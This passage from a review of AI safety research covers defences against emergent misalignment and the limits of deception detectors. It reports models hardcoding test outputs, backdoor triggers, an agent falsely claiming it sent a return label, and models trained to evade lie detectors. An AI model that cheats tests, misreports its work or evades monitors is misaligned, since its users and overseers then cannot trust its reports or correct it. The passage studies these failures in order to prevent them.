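Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on flawed code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then asked it unrelated questions. Preventative steering cut the share of misaligned answers by 96.6 per cent on average. With the medical data, the share fell from 19.8 to 0.2 per cent. Steering also reduced bad answers within some of the training subjects, including law, where they fell from 22.7 to 3.9 per cent. The researchers consider this a drawback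 because they want a defence that still lets the model learn what the narrow training data teaches, but a developer who also wants to prevent bad legal advice would consider it a benefit.

The method did badly in reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter model that practised school mathematics improved from 66 to 91 per cent without steering. It stayed at 66 per cent when the researchers added a weak evil vector, and fell to 38 per cent with a strong one. Steering probably worsened the attempts the model learned from, and the model practised with steering that was later removed.

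Ward and colleagues had more success in reinforcement learning with a vector specific to the misbehaviour they wanted to prevent, which was cheating on arithmetic puzzles. They computed it from the difference between attempts that cheated and attempts that did not. Steering with it reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than one trained with their removable adapters. The experiments differ in model and task as well as vector, so it is unclear how much a more specific vector helps.

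### Steering in the wrong direction

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found that steering a model away from a bad trait during training can double the resulting misalignment. They fine-tuned all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, and an average of 24.2 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they subtracted the direction for the misaligned character throughout training, the average rose to 49.7 per cent.

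The increase appeared in all three training runs, which used different seeds, and it grew with the strength of the steering. In one run, the rate was 24.0 per cent without steering, 37.8 per cent at the weaker setting and 51.2 per cent at the stronger. Subtracting a random direction of the same size gave 15.5 to 19.4 per cent, so the increase did not come from disturbing the model in general.

The example with a target of 5 explains why this could happen. If the training program subtracts 5, the weights have to produce 10 to reach the target, and they still produce 10 when the subtraction stops. Drake and Eberstadt give a similar explanation, that training strengthens the misaligned character to compensate. Their result therefore fits the logic of preventative steering, but it also means that steering with the wrong sign could strengthen the trait it was meant to prevent. They tested one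 small model, fully fine-tuned on one dataset, with eight questions, and have not shown that the result holds for larger models.

*Projection* is another way to oppose a trait. If u is a direction of length 1, the training program replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − (h · u)u

which removes everything that points along u, however much there is. The weights cannot compensate by producing more of it, as they can when the program subtracts a fixed amount. Nadaf removed four such directions at each of several layers while fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, so this is weak evidence that projection can separate the task from the trait. Applying the same projection to the gradient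 instead of the activations had no effect.

Drake and Eberstadt got a better separation using a single direction and a model trained on insecure code. Projection cut misaligned answers in a 32-billion-parameter model from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, while a random direction cut them only to 4.4 per cent. The model still wrote insecure code 8 per cent of the time, against 10.4 per cent with the random direction. Each condition was run only once. Drake and Eberstadt warn that removing the direction could backfire with openly harmful data such as the medical advice, but they base the warning on subtraction, and projection may not have that problem.

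A harmful trait can also form through features that a block does not cover. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises a chosen set of internal features during fine-tuning. This reliably suppressed emergent misalignment for one pass through the data, but misaligned behaviour gradually returned with further passes, even when the penalty was strong. Adding newly found features to the set kept the rate lower, so the first set had evidently missed some of the features involved. A developer cannot easily know when a set is complete.

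### Why training picks up the trait at all

How much misalignment fine-tuning causes depends partly on the method. Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, once with *LoRA* and once with full fine-tuning. LoRA is a popular low-cost method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. The model trained with LoRA gave misaligned answers 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning on the same data.

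Their explanation is that a model with few adjustable parameters cannot easily build a separate mechanism for writing flawed code. It can lower its loss more easily by adopting a bad character that it already represents. As evidence, they measured how the loss on insecure code changed when they pushed the model slightly towards that character. Before fine-tuning, the slope was −0.52, meaning that the push lowered the loss. After full fine-tuning, it was only about −0.004, as if the character were no longer necessary. But the slope before fine-tuning was −0.37 even for secure code, so much of the benefit was unrelated to the flaws.

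Drake and Eberstadt then compared four datasets after full fine-tuning. The datasets where the character had a larger effect on the loss also caused more misalignment.

| Training data | Size of the slope after training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Reckless advice on extreme sports | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

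How explicitly harmful the data looked was a worse guide, since the sports advice was rated highest. Four datasets with one run each are too few to establish a rule. The slopes also come from models that were already trained, so a developer would need an equally good measurement from before training to make a forecast. A developer also can't assume that full fine-tuning on code is safe, because it does misalign GPT-4o.

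### Asking for the bad behaviour in the prompt

*Inoculation prompting* works on the same principle as preventative steering but uses words instead of a vector. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. The model should then learn to behave badly only when asked.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When the researchers instead put "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of every training example and left that line out of the test, the model almost never answered in Spanish, but it still often used capitals.

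This may be because the instruction lowers the loss on Spanish but not on capitals. Suppose the model normally gives a probability of 0.01 to beginning an answer in Spanish. Its loss on that first token is 4.6, so training makes Spanish much more likely. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is only 0.1 and there is little left to learn. The instruction does not mention capitals, so they remain surprising and training continues to teach them. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that an instruction that makes a trait less surprising reduces the pressure to change how the model behaves across all contexts.

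The method also works when only part of the data is bad. GPT-4.1 answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time after training on a dataset that was half Spanish and half French. When the researchers added the instruction only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

They then tested the method on emergent misalignment. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it on three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. One dataset contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking, and the third contained unpopular but not malicious tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. However, the instruction has to describe the problem. One that mentioned subtle errors in code worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors failed. This may also explain why insecure code caused little misalignment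 in a control experiment by Betley's group, where the request explained that the flawed code was for a security course.

A developer does not need to know every detail of the trait. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure programs, each with a secret trigger in the prompt, into 6,000 secure ones. Training with an instruction to be evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" made the trigger largely ineffective, even though the instruction did not identify the trigger or the examples that contained it. A general instruction to be evil, with no mention of a trigger, was much less effective.

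### Cheating in code and other uses

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a common form of cheating. Each training example contained a programming problem, one visible test and a solution that passed the test by writing the expected value into the code. If the test checked that the function turned 3 into 9, the solution might simply return 9. A model fine-tuned on such examples learns to do the same.

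The researchers left the solutions unchanged but added an instruction to the training prompts asking for code that works only on the given test. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way cheated less and solved more problems correctly when tested without the instruction. With the best two of the four instructions tried, it solved more problems than it had before fine-tuning, even though every training solution was a cheat. It had apparently still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the benefit did not come just from using different prompts in training and testing.

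The method also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and a false association between mentions of a restaurant's ambience and good reviews. Its effect can depend on wording, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective against sycophancy than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

Developers can narrow down the candidate instructions before training by checking which ones bring out the unwanted behaviour most strongly. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, the strength of this effect correlated (0.57 to 0.90) with how well the instruction later protected the model. The check failed for the Qwen model because none of the instructions made it cheat before training, although they still worked when used in training.

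The effect of inoculation on emergent misalignment varies between models. It reduced misalignment by only about 42 per cent on average in the 7-billion-parameter model that Kaczér and colleagues used, but by more in a 32-billion-parameter model. In the 32-billion-parameter model that Drake and Eberstadt trained on insecure code, inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 4.75 per cent to none. It also reduced how often that model wrote insecure code, from about 28 to 10 per cent, whereas the models that Tan's group trained still wrote it. Drake and Eberstadt's instructions presented the flawed code as a legitimate security exercise, while those from Tan's group asked for a malicious assistant.

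Cheating in reinforcement learning matters more than one would expect from these small rates. Ward and colleagues cite research in which reward hacking seemed able to lead to deception and the sabotage of research. Developers who cannot remove every loophole from their training tasks therefore have reason to stop the cheating from spreading into other behaviour.

### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

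A model that has learned to misbehave on request may also misbehave when a prompt resembles the request. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in their inoculated models, even though the models had not seen that prompt in training and it does not ask for malice.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined the problem in GPT-4.1 after training it on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The model gave misaligned answers under various system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), including a benign one. Like inoculation, mixing benign examples into the bad data or fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards could leave misalignment that returned when a prompt contained cues from the bad training data.

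An inoculated model can therefore resemble a password-locked one, except that nobody chose the password and many prompts may work. The standard questions used to test for emergent misalignment do not mention code, so a model trained on insecure code may pass them but behave badly as a programming assistant, where cues from its training data are common. Because passing the standard questions alone is weak evidence that the trait did not form, a developer should also test an inoculated model with the original instruction, harmless paraphrases of it, and prompts on the subject of the training data.

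### General restraints on training

Some defences limit what fine-tuning can change without describing the trait. The simplest adds a penalty to the loss:

L = L_task + λ × KL

The *KL divergence* measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another version penalises changes in the activations instead. A developer can also add ordinary, well-behaved conversations to the training data, so that adopting a bad character would raise the loss on those conversations.

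Kaczér and colleagues improve on this last defence by selecting the conversations. They compute the loss on each answer under the original model and under several models that they have deliberately misaligned with other data. Apart from a small correction, the score is

s = (L_misaligned − L_original) / L_original

An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the original model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores 0.5. High-scoring answers are less likely under the misaligned models than under the original, so training on them pushes against misalignment. Many of the top answers were refusals. Training on these made the model less coherent, so the researchers removed them.

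The table shows how much each defence reduced misaligned answers in the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four bad datasets. The last column shows how well the model learned, on average, three versions of an arithmetic task in which symbols such as + and − had swapped meanings. This tests whether a defence also prevents harmless learning.

| Defence | Cut in misaligned answers | Score on altered arithmetic |
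|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34% |
| KL penalty | 92% | 0.3% |
| Penalty on changed activations | 2% | 34% |
| Preventative steering | 97% | 35% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42% | 36% |
| 5% random benign data | 87% | 34% |
| 5% selected benign data | 94% | 36% |

The KL penalty prevented the model from learning the altered arithmetic at all. It did not stop another model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, so how much the penalty hinders learning seems to depend on how strongly a task conflicts with what the model already does. Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that misalignment returns after a little training without the penalty.

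They recommend selected benign data as the best compromise, because it also preserved the narrow lessons. However, most of their scores come from single runs, and they measured broad misalignment with standard questions. *Conditional misalignment* found that such questions can fail to detect misalignment that remains after training with benign data, so the 94 per cent figure may overstate how much broad misalignment the defence prevented.

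Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, strengthen the KL penalty only when a batch of training data looks dangerous. A probe on the model's activations, or a second model that reads its answers, gives the batch a risk score s between 0 and 1. The weight of the penalty is then

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s

and the ordinary loss gets the remaining weight, 1 − β. If β ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, a harmless batch gets a weight of 0.1 on the penalty and the most dangerous one gets 0.9.

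They tested this on a direct attack, fine-tuning models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples. Unprotected models then complied with about 97 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 2 to 9 per cent for models trained with the adaptive penalty. An existing method that constrains fine-tuning achieved 4 to 14 per cent, so the improvement over the best alternative is much smaller than the improvement over no protection. This defence also depends on recognising harm in a batch, which would be difficult with the harmless-looking data that can pass on a trait.

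Developers may be able to avoid some misalignment by training less. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and reports that models usually master the task before they become misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of the task performance. A lower learning rate removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the performance. To know when to stop, a developer has to test saved copies of the model for misalignment, so early stopping works only for traits that the tests can reveal, whereas lowering the learning rate does not require such tests.

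### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

All these defences apply to fine-tuning, but pretraining may already have taught a model what behaviour to expect from an AI. Pretraining data include novels about machines that turn on their makers, and articles and research papers about AI systems that might deceive people. Later training teaches the model that it is an AI assistant. If the model then draws on what it has read about AI, those texts could help cause the behaviour they describe. The researcher Alex Turner described this idea in 2025 as *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

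A developer who accepts the hypothesis could remove some of these stories or add text about AI systems that behave well. Both changes would have drawbacks. Removing the research papers would make the model less useful for work on AI safety, and a model trained only on text about trustworthy AI might be poor at recognising an untrustworthy system. The benefit also has to last through fine-tuning, which changes how a model applies what it has learned.

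Indirect evidence supports the first part of the hypothesis, that pretraining supplies the material for a bad character. Drake and Eberstadt took the direction for the misaligned character from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.1 per cent when a random direction was added. In a model without instruction training, the same kind of steering mostly produced incoherent text. A model seems to represent the character after pretraining but to need later training to act it out. Neither result shows that the character comes from stories about AI rather than stories about human villains.

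To show that positive text about AI reduces misalignment, an experiment has to vary that text and keep everything else the same. In *Emergent misalignment and realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on positive text about AI, which appeared to undo the misalignment. A reader objected that they had not compared this with fine-tuning on text unrelated to AI. Further training on any text might make a model forget misaligned behaviour it had recently learned. Results from Kaczér and colleagues strengthen this objection, because adding conversations with no particular connection to AI to the training data also prevented most misalignment. The experiment by Tennant's group is therefore weak evidence that the positive message caused the improvement.

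### When to introduce safety data

A developer that changes the pretraining data must also decide when to introduce the changes. Material introduced late may have only a shallow effect, but the model may not yet be able to use material introduced early. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety data at the start, 20 per cent of the way through or 60 per cent of the way through. Until then, each model was trained only on text that a classifier had rated safe. A fourth model was trained only on such text throughout.

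The safety data came from the *Safety Pretraining* project. It included the project's conversations with refusals, and harmful web pages rewritten to explain why the behaviour they described was dangerous. In one version, the researchers also scattered a special tag through harmful text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can drop any draft after which the model assigns the tag a high probability.

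With ordinary sampling, the models that began training on safety data after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining were the safest right after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, which can weaken a model's refusals, introducing the safety data from the start or after 20 per cent worked best. Of the starting points tested, only 20 per cent did well in both comparisons. The search procedure that uses the tag worked best when the safety data was included from the start, probably because the model had more time to associate the tag with harm.

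Starting early did not make the models noticeably less capable. Average scores on standard benchmarks were 37.2 per cent when the intervention started at the beginning of training, 36.7 per cent when it started 20 per cent of the way through, and 35.6 per cent when it started 60 per cent of the way through. Models with earlier starts also refused fewer harmless requests, and probes on their activations separated safe from harmful text more cleanly.

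The experiment does not show whether the same amount of safety data would work better early or late, because the models that started earlier also received more of it. The model that started after 60 per cent of training had 240 billion tokens left, while the one that started after 20 per cent had 480 billion. The poor result for safe text alone is more informative because, like the work on toxic language, it suggests that a model needs some exposure to harmful material to learn to refuse it.

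### What each method must know in advance

Developers have to choose among these methods before they know whether a harmful trait will form, and the methods require different kinds of knowledge about that trait.

| Method | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| Preventative steering | a name for the trait and prompts that make the model show it |
| Projection or blocked features | the directions or features that carry the trait, with few omissions |
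| Inoculation prompting | a description of the trait that accounts for the bad data |
| KL penalty | an original model whose behaviour is acceptable |
| Selected benign data | other misaligned models that went wrong in a similar way |
| Adaptive penalty | a probe or judge that can recognise harmful batches |
| Early stopping | a test that reveals the trait during training |
| Changed pretraining data | a correct theory of which text causes the trait |

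The KL penalty requires the least knowledge of the trait, but it also interfered most with harmless learning. It penalises the changes a developer wants along with the ones they are worried about. Steering and inoculation are more selective because the developer specifies which trait to oppose, so they offer less protection against a trait that nobody has thought of.

A broad description can cover some of that gap. The instruction about a malicious assistant worked on a dataset of odd musical tastes, where a developer would have had little reason to expect malice. But the same instruction did little against a hidden trigger until it mentioned a trigger. A developer who suspects a dataset without knowing what is wrong with it could first fine-tune a small disposable model on it, see which traits appear, and choose the vector or instruction to match. This test would miss any trait that appears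 only in larger models. When Drake and Eberstadt used LoRA to train on insecure code, the 32-billion-parameter model became broadly misaligned but the 7-billion-parameter model did not.

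## What can go wrong when developers act on a prediction

Every method described so far will sometimes be wrong, and the developer usually has to act before finding out. Even a correct prediction can lead to harm if the developer's response hides the danger instead of removing it, or shuts out people who had good reasons for their requests.

### False alarms

When a dangerous trait is rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is good. Suppose 1 model in 100 has the trait, and a detector flags 95 per cent of the models that have it and 5 per cent of those that don't. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 95 of the 100 with the trait and 495 of the 9,900 without it, so about 84 per cent of its alarms would be false.

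| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models with the trait | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 models without it | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged models, or about 16 per cent, have the trait. A clean result is more reliable in this example, since only about 1 in 1,900 unflagged models has it.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the trait is, and nobody knows how common the traits that worry developers most are. If 1 model in 10 had the trait, 68 per cent of alarms would be correct, but if 1 in 1,000 had it, only about 2 per cent would be. Two developers could therefore see the same alarm and reasonably disagree about what to do.

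A second test removes most of the false positives if its errors are independent of those of the first. If the developer runs another detector with the same error rates on the 590 flagged models, it will flag about 90 of the 95 that have the trait and about 25 of the 495 that don't, so 78 per cent of the models flagged twice have the trait. But the two tests together miss about 10 of the 100 dangerous models instead of 5.

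Adding a second detector helps much less if both detectors make the same mistakes. If the second wrongly flags half of the 495 harmless models that the first flagged, only 27 per cent of the models flagged twice have the trait. For example, the double negatives that misled the deception probes of Taylor and colleagues might well have misled another probe trained on similar data. A different kind of test, such as fine-tuning on a correct solution, is more likely to make different mistakes.

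Measured error rates vary widely. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If 1 answer in 100 were deceptive, about half of the alarms would be right. Lowering the cut-off catches more deceptive answers but also produces more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave's own detector caught about 35 per cent of deceptive answers at its strictest setting and 99.8 per cent when set to flag a quarter of the honest ones. At the looser setting, only about 4 per cent of alarms would be right if 1 answer in 100 were deceptive.

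Detectors have done worse on agents carrying out long tasks. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks in simulated versions of everyday applications such as Gmail and Amazon. One agent had to forward a return label but found the attachment unreadable. It created a text file with the label's filename, sent that instead, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. A probe set to flag 2 per cent of honest runs caught 56.8 per cent of deceptive ones, but when set to flag 1 per cent it caught only 18.9 per cent. If 1 run in 100 were deceptive, 22 per cent of alarms would be correct at the first setting and 16 per cent at the second. The stricter setting made alarms less reliable because it removed two-thirds of the true alarms but only half of the false ones.

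There are reasons to treat these two figures with caution. Another language model decided which runs were deceptive by comparing the agent's report with the record of its actions. The researchers also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts, so they would have missed any signal that existed only inside the agent. The rates also apply to single runs. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, an honest model would set off about 100 alarms in 10,000 runs, so a developer also has to decide how many alarms to treat as evidence of deception.

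In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Google DeepMind researchers Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that anyone can yet measure the error rate that matters most, that of a detector for *strategic deception*. This is deception in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. To test such a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they have few. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, for example, may have learned only to respond that way to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

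It can also be unclear what a model believes. Researchers gave Google's Gemini a plausible prompt telling it that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. If the prompt changed what the model takes to be true, then "I am Qwen" is not a lie, and a lie detector would be right not to flag it. With the less plausible prompts from a standard honesty test, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always ended the pretence. A researcher who labelled every false statement in both cases as deception would get an error rate that combined missed lies with false statements the model may have believed.

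Smith and colleagues argue that developers need evidence that a detector works before they rely on it alone to justify costly steps, such as pausing a deployment. A 16 per cent chance that a model has a serious trait is a good reason to spend a few days on further tests, but a much weaker reason to discard a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The missing comparison

If a developer adds a safeguard and no incident follows, it is hard to tell whether the safeguard worked or the forecast was wrong, and waiting longer helps little. Suppose the developer thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that a real danger would have a 10 per cent chance of causing an incident each year even with the safeguard. After a year without an incident, the probability that the danger is real falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. If the safeguard works perfectly, the probability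 does not change.

Developers can restore the comparison most directly by training an untreated twin, the same model without the safeguard. Researchers did this with small models in the data filtering studies, and for a short fine-tuning run a twin costs little. For a leading model, it would mean paying for pretraining twice and creating the system the developer feared. Training runs can also turn out differently by chance, so one pair of models is a tiny sample. Testing a twin in the laboratory can show that the untreated model is more capable or worse behaved, but not how many people would have misused it if it had been released.

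Giving one model two versions of each test takes fewer resources. Zhang and colleagues paired each of their 477 tasks with a version that left out the source of pressure, such as a message threatening the agent's future use or a limit on how often it could query a service. If an agent misreports its work more often in the pressured version, the task's difficulty can't be the reason. An agent may finish without encountering the pressure, which weakens the comparison, so the researchers record whether the agent encountered it. Researchers can use this design to find what brings out a behaviour, but not to tell whether a safeguard prevented it.

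Small replicas let a developer repeat both arms of an experiment many times, but the results may not carry over to the large model. In Howe's early experiments on small networks, the forecasting rule that best avoided false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 steps in ordinary runs. It failed when Howe changed the training in ways that shifted the timing, because those changes disrupted the measurements that had kept false alarms down. Alarm thresholds fitted to networks doing arithmetic also failed on networks recognising handwritten digits, and vice versa. These networks differ far more from a leading language model than from each other. A replica may also be too small to develop the trait at all, as happened with the 7-billion-parameter model that Drake and Eberstadt trained on insecure code.

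Researchers can also plant a trait, as they did with password-locked models and sleeper agents, and test whether a method finds or removes it. *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates auditing techniques on models with planted hidden behaviours. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report that narrow fine-tuning leaves clearly readable traces in a model's activations, which strengthens the objection that planted traits are unusually easy to detect.

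Smith and colleagues add that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does but not necessarily what it believes, so a model trained to lie may only have learned to produce certain sentences. Researchers can instead try to plant a false belief by training a model on invented documents, but this works less well for implausible beliefs, and they have to check each time whether it worked. If they also train the model to conceal the belief, they lose the simplest check, asking the model what it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model that thinks the user is a woman may write differently even if it won't state the belief.

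For the gravest harms, developers can compare models only on the separate steps of a dangerous project, and they have to infer the steps' combined effect. Steph Guerra of the think tank Rand points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that nobody can test the whole path to a biological weapon, because that would mean letting someone build one. In the same article, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which tests models for AI companies, contrasts this with hacking, where a jump in ability is easy to detect because the whole test can run on computers. A comparable test in biology would need slow and costly laboratory experiments.

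### Training on a detector's verdict

A developer with a working detector may be tempted to also use it in training, by rewarding the model for answers the detector accepts. Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on the conditions.

After a developer trains a model against a detector, a good score could mean either that the model is honest or that it has learned to evade the detector. To find out which, the developer needs another test that had no influence on the training. This is the main argument for keeping some tests out of training altogether, and many AI safety researchers strongly endorse it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes two well-known versions. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly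 favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 the blogger thezvi called training with such tools "The Most Forbidden Technique".

A test kept out of training has to differ enough from the training material to be informative, but not so much that it measures something else. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the reserved test must involve the same mechanism as the material used to develop the fix, but in a new scenario, subject or format. The researchers held back some games from a collection of text adventures to test for power-seeking, and used a different dataset for hallucination. For *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text it reads, they held back tasks that use tools. They also ran an automated audit that generates its own situations. Good results on all of these would suggest that a fix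 works beyond the examples used to develop it, though the same failure could still arise through another mechanism.

Even a test kept out of training becomes less reliable if the developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose a test misses a trait 5 per cent of the time, and a developer keeps retraining until a version passes. If ten versions all have the trait and the test's misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The developer should therefore record how many versions it has tried and save at least one test for the final candidate.

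Developers can also train on a monitoring signal by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines such a case at OpenAI. During some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, the language models that graded each attempt had access to the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. That reasoning is useful for monitoring only if the model has not learned to write it for a grader. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake had not made the reasoning harder to monitor, and Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis.

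Some researchers think a ban on using detectors in training would be a mistake. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* points out that all training rewards a stand-in for what the developer wants. Developers already train on a model's behaviour, although this too can teach a model to look good without being good. Using the model's activations might make some goals easier to specify, such as behaving well for the right reasons rather than only because it has recognised a test.

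The essay also argues that training tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss. A detector has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well on a task, but if the model can do equally well by learning something harmless, the detector only has to make the harmful route harder than the harmless one. The essay therefore expresses most hope for using activations to influence what a model generalises from its data, as in preventing emergent misalignment, and most concern about repeatedly updating a detector during training, which could leave the model hard to probe at all. If the detector stays fixed, developers could probably train a new one afterwards to check the model, though the essay leaves this question open.

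A commenter replied that training on activations differs from training on behaviour because it leaves the developer nothing further back to examine. A developer who trains on behaviour can still look for trouble in the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still examine the activations. The essay's author answered that there are many ways to read activations and that some may still work when others fail. The author also doubts that much would be lost, since no existing lie detector seems reliable enough for a final audit.

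That last point fairly describes today's detectors, but developers still need a reserved test. If detectors improve, a developer that has trained on all of them will have no independent one left. The commenter also worried about the burden of proof. Companies tend to use a technique that seems to work unless someone has shown that it hides the problem, and the commenter thinks they should first have to show that it doesn't.

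Companies that sell such techniques have a financial interest in their use. Goodfire, which develops tools for understanding models' internals, describes current training as expensive guesswork, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the recipe and start again. It argues for steering the process while it runs. Its complaint about waste is reasonable, but isn't evidence that a steered model would be easier to audit. Adding a vector during training at least doesn't reward the model for a low score on a detector. It can still backfire in other ways, as it did when Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from a bad trait.

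### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Economists met this problem long before AI developers did. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the subject, Oskar Morgenstern thought that any influential economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Traffic forecasts can fail in the same way, because drivers avoid roads forecast to be jammed. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that Perdomo and colleagues gave the problem its modern form in 2020.

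Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a fixed source, whatever the predictor does. In performative prediction the source depends on the predictor. If θ stands for the predictor's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it, the average loss is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ is the loss on one case z. This is the *performative risk*. Changing θ changes the predictions and also the cases on which they will be judged, so a predictor that did well on past data can do badly once people act on it.

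Suppose a company publishes a forecast p of the chance that its next model will cause a serious incident in its first year, and takes more care the higher the forecast is. With invented numbers, let the actual chance be 0.30 − 0.5p. A forecast of 30 per cent would lower the actual chance to 15 per cent, so the forecaster would seem to have exaggerated. A forecast of 20 per cent would be accurate, but it would leave the public less safe, with an actual chance of 20 per cent. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* makes the general point that accurate forecasts are not always desirable when they influence the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes accuracy for its own sake from predicting something in order to prevent it, as doctors do with illness.

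When developers act on a forecast, their response may make it impossible for any forecast to be accurate. In 1954 Franco Modigliani and others proved that a forecast can match the outcome it causes, provided that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Safety policies often use thresholds, which break that condition. Suppose a company holds a model back whenever the forecast chance of an incident is 20 per cent or more, which cuts the actual chance to 2 per cent. If the forecast is lower, the company releases the model, and the actual chance is 30 per cent. Any forecast of 20 per cent or more will be too high, and any lower forecast will be too low.

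Acting on a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. The remedy is to make the forecast conditional. "The chance of dangerous behaviour is 30 per cent if we release the model as it is and 2 per cent if we hold it back" can be right whichever the company does. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats using a prediction as an intervention, in the same sense as giving a patient a drug. A conditional forecast separates the effect of that intervention from the danger the model poses. The company will still see only one of the two outcomes, so it needs twins, replicas or planted traits to check the forecast for the other.

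A detector's score is a forecast of how a model will behave, and training on the score makes the forecast performative, meaning that it affects the behaviour it predicts. The error rates that researchers measured before training may no longer apply to the trained model. A published forecast that AI systems will deceive people may also end up in the pretraining data of later models, which is one route to self-fulfilling misalignment if that hypothesis is right. Performative prediction is broader than Cundy and Gleave's concern that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, because a forecast can change the outcome even if nobody is trying to get a good score.

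*When Predictions Shape Reality* also describes a cycle in which predictions change the world, and the next predictor is trained on data from that changed world. This can happen with a filter on users' requests. Once the filter blocks a request, the developer never learns whether the user meant harm. If the developer then uses blocked requests as examples of danger to train the next filter, that filter will learn the first one's mistakes. Having people review a random sample of requests, including blocked ones, would help correct this.

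### Legitimate users turned away

Very few of the people who ask a model about viruses or computer attacks intend harm, so an even larger share of alarms are false when developers filter users' requests than when they test models. If 10 requests in a million are malicious, a filter that catches nearly all of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will stop about 1,000 harmless requests for every malicious one.

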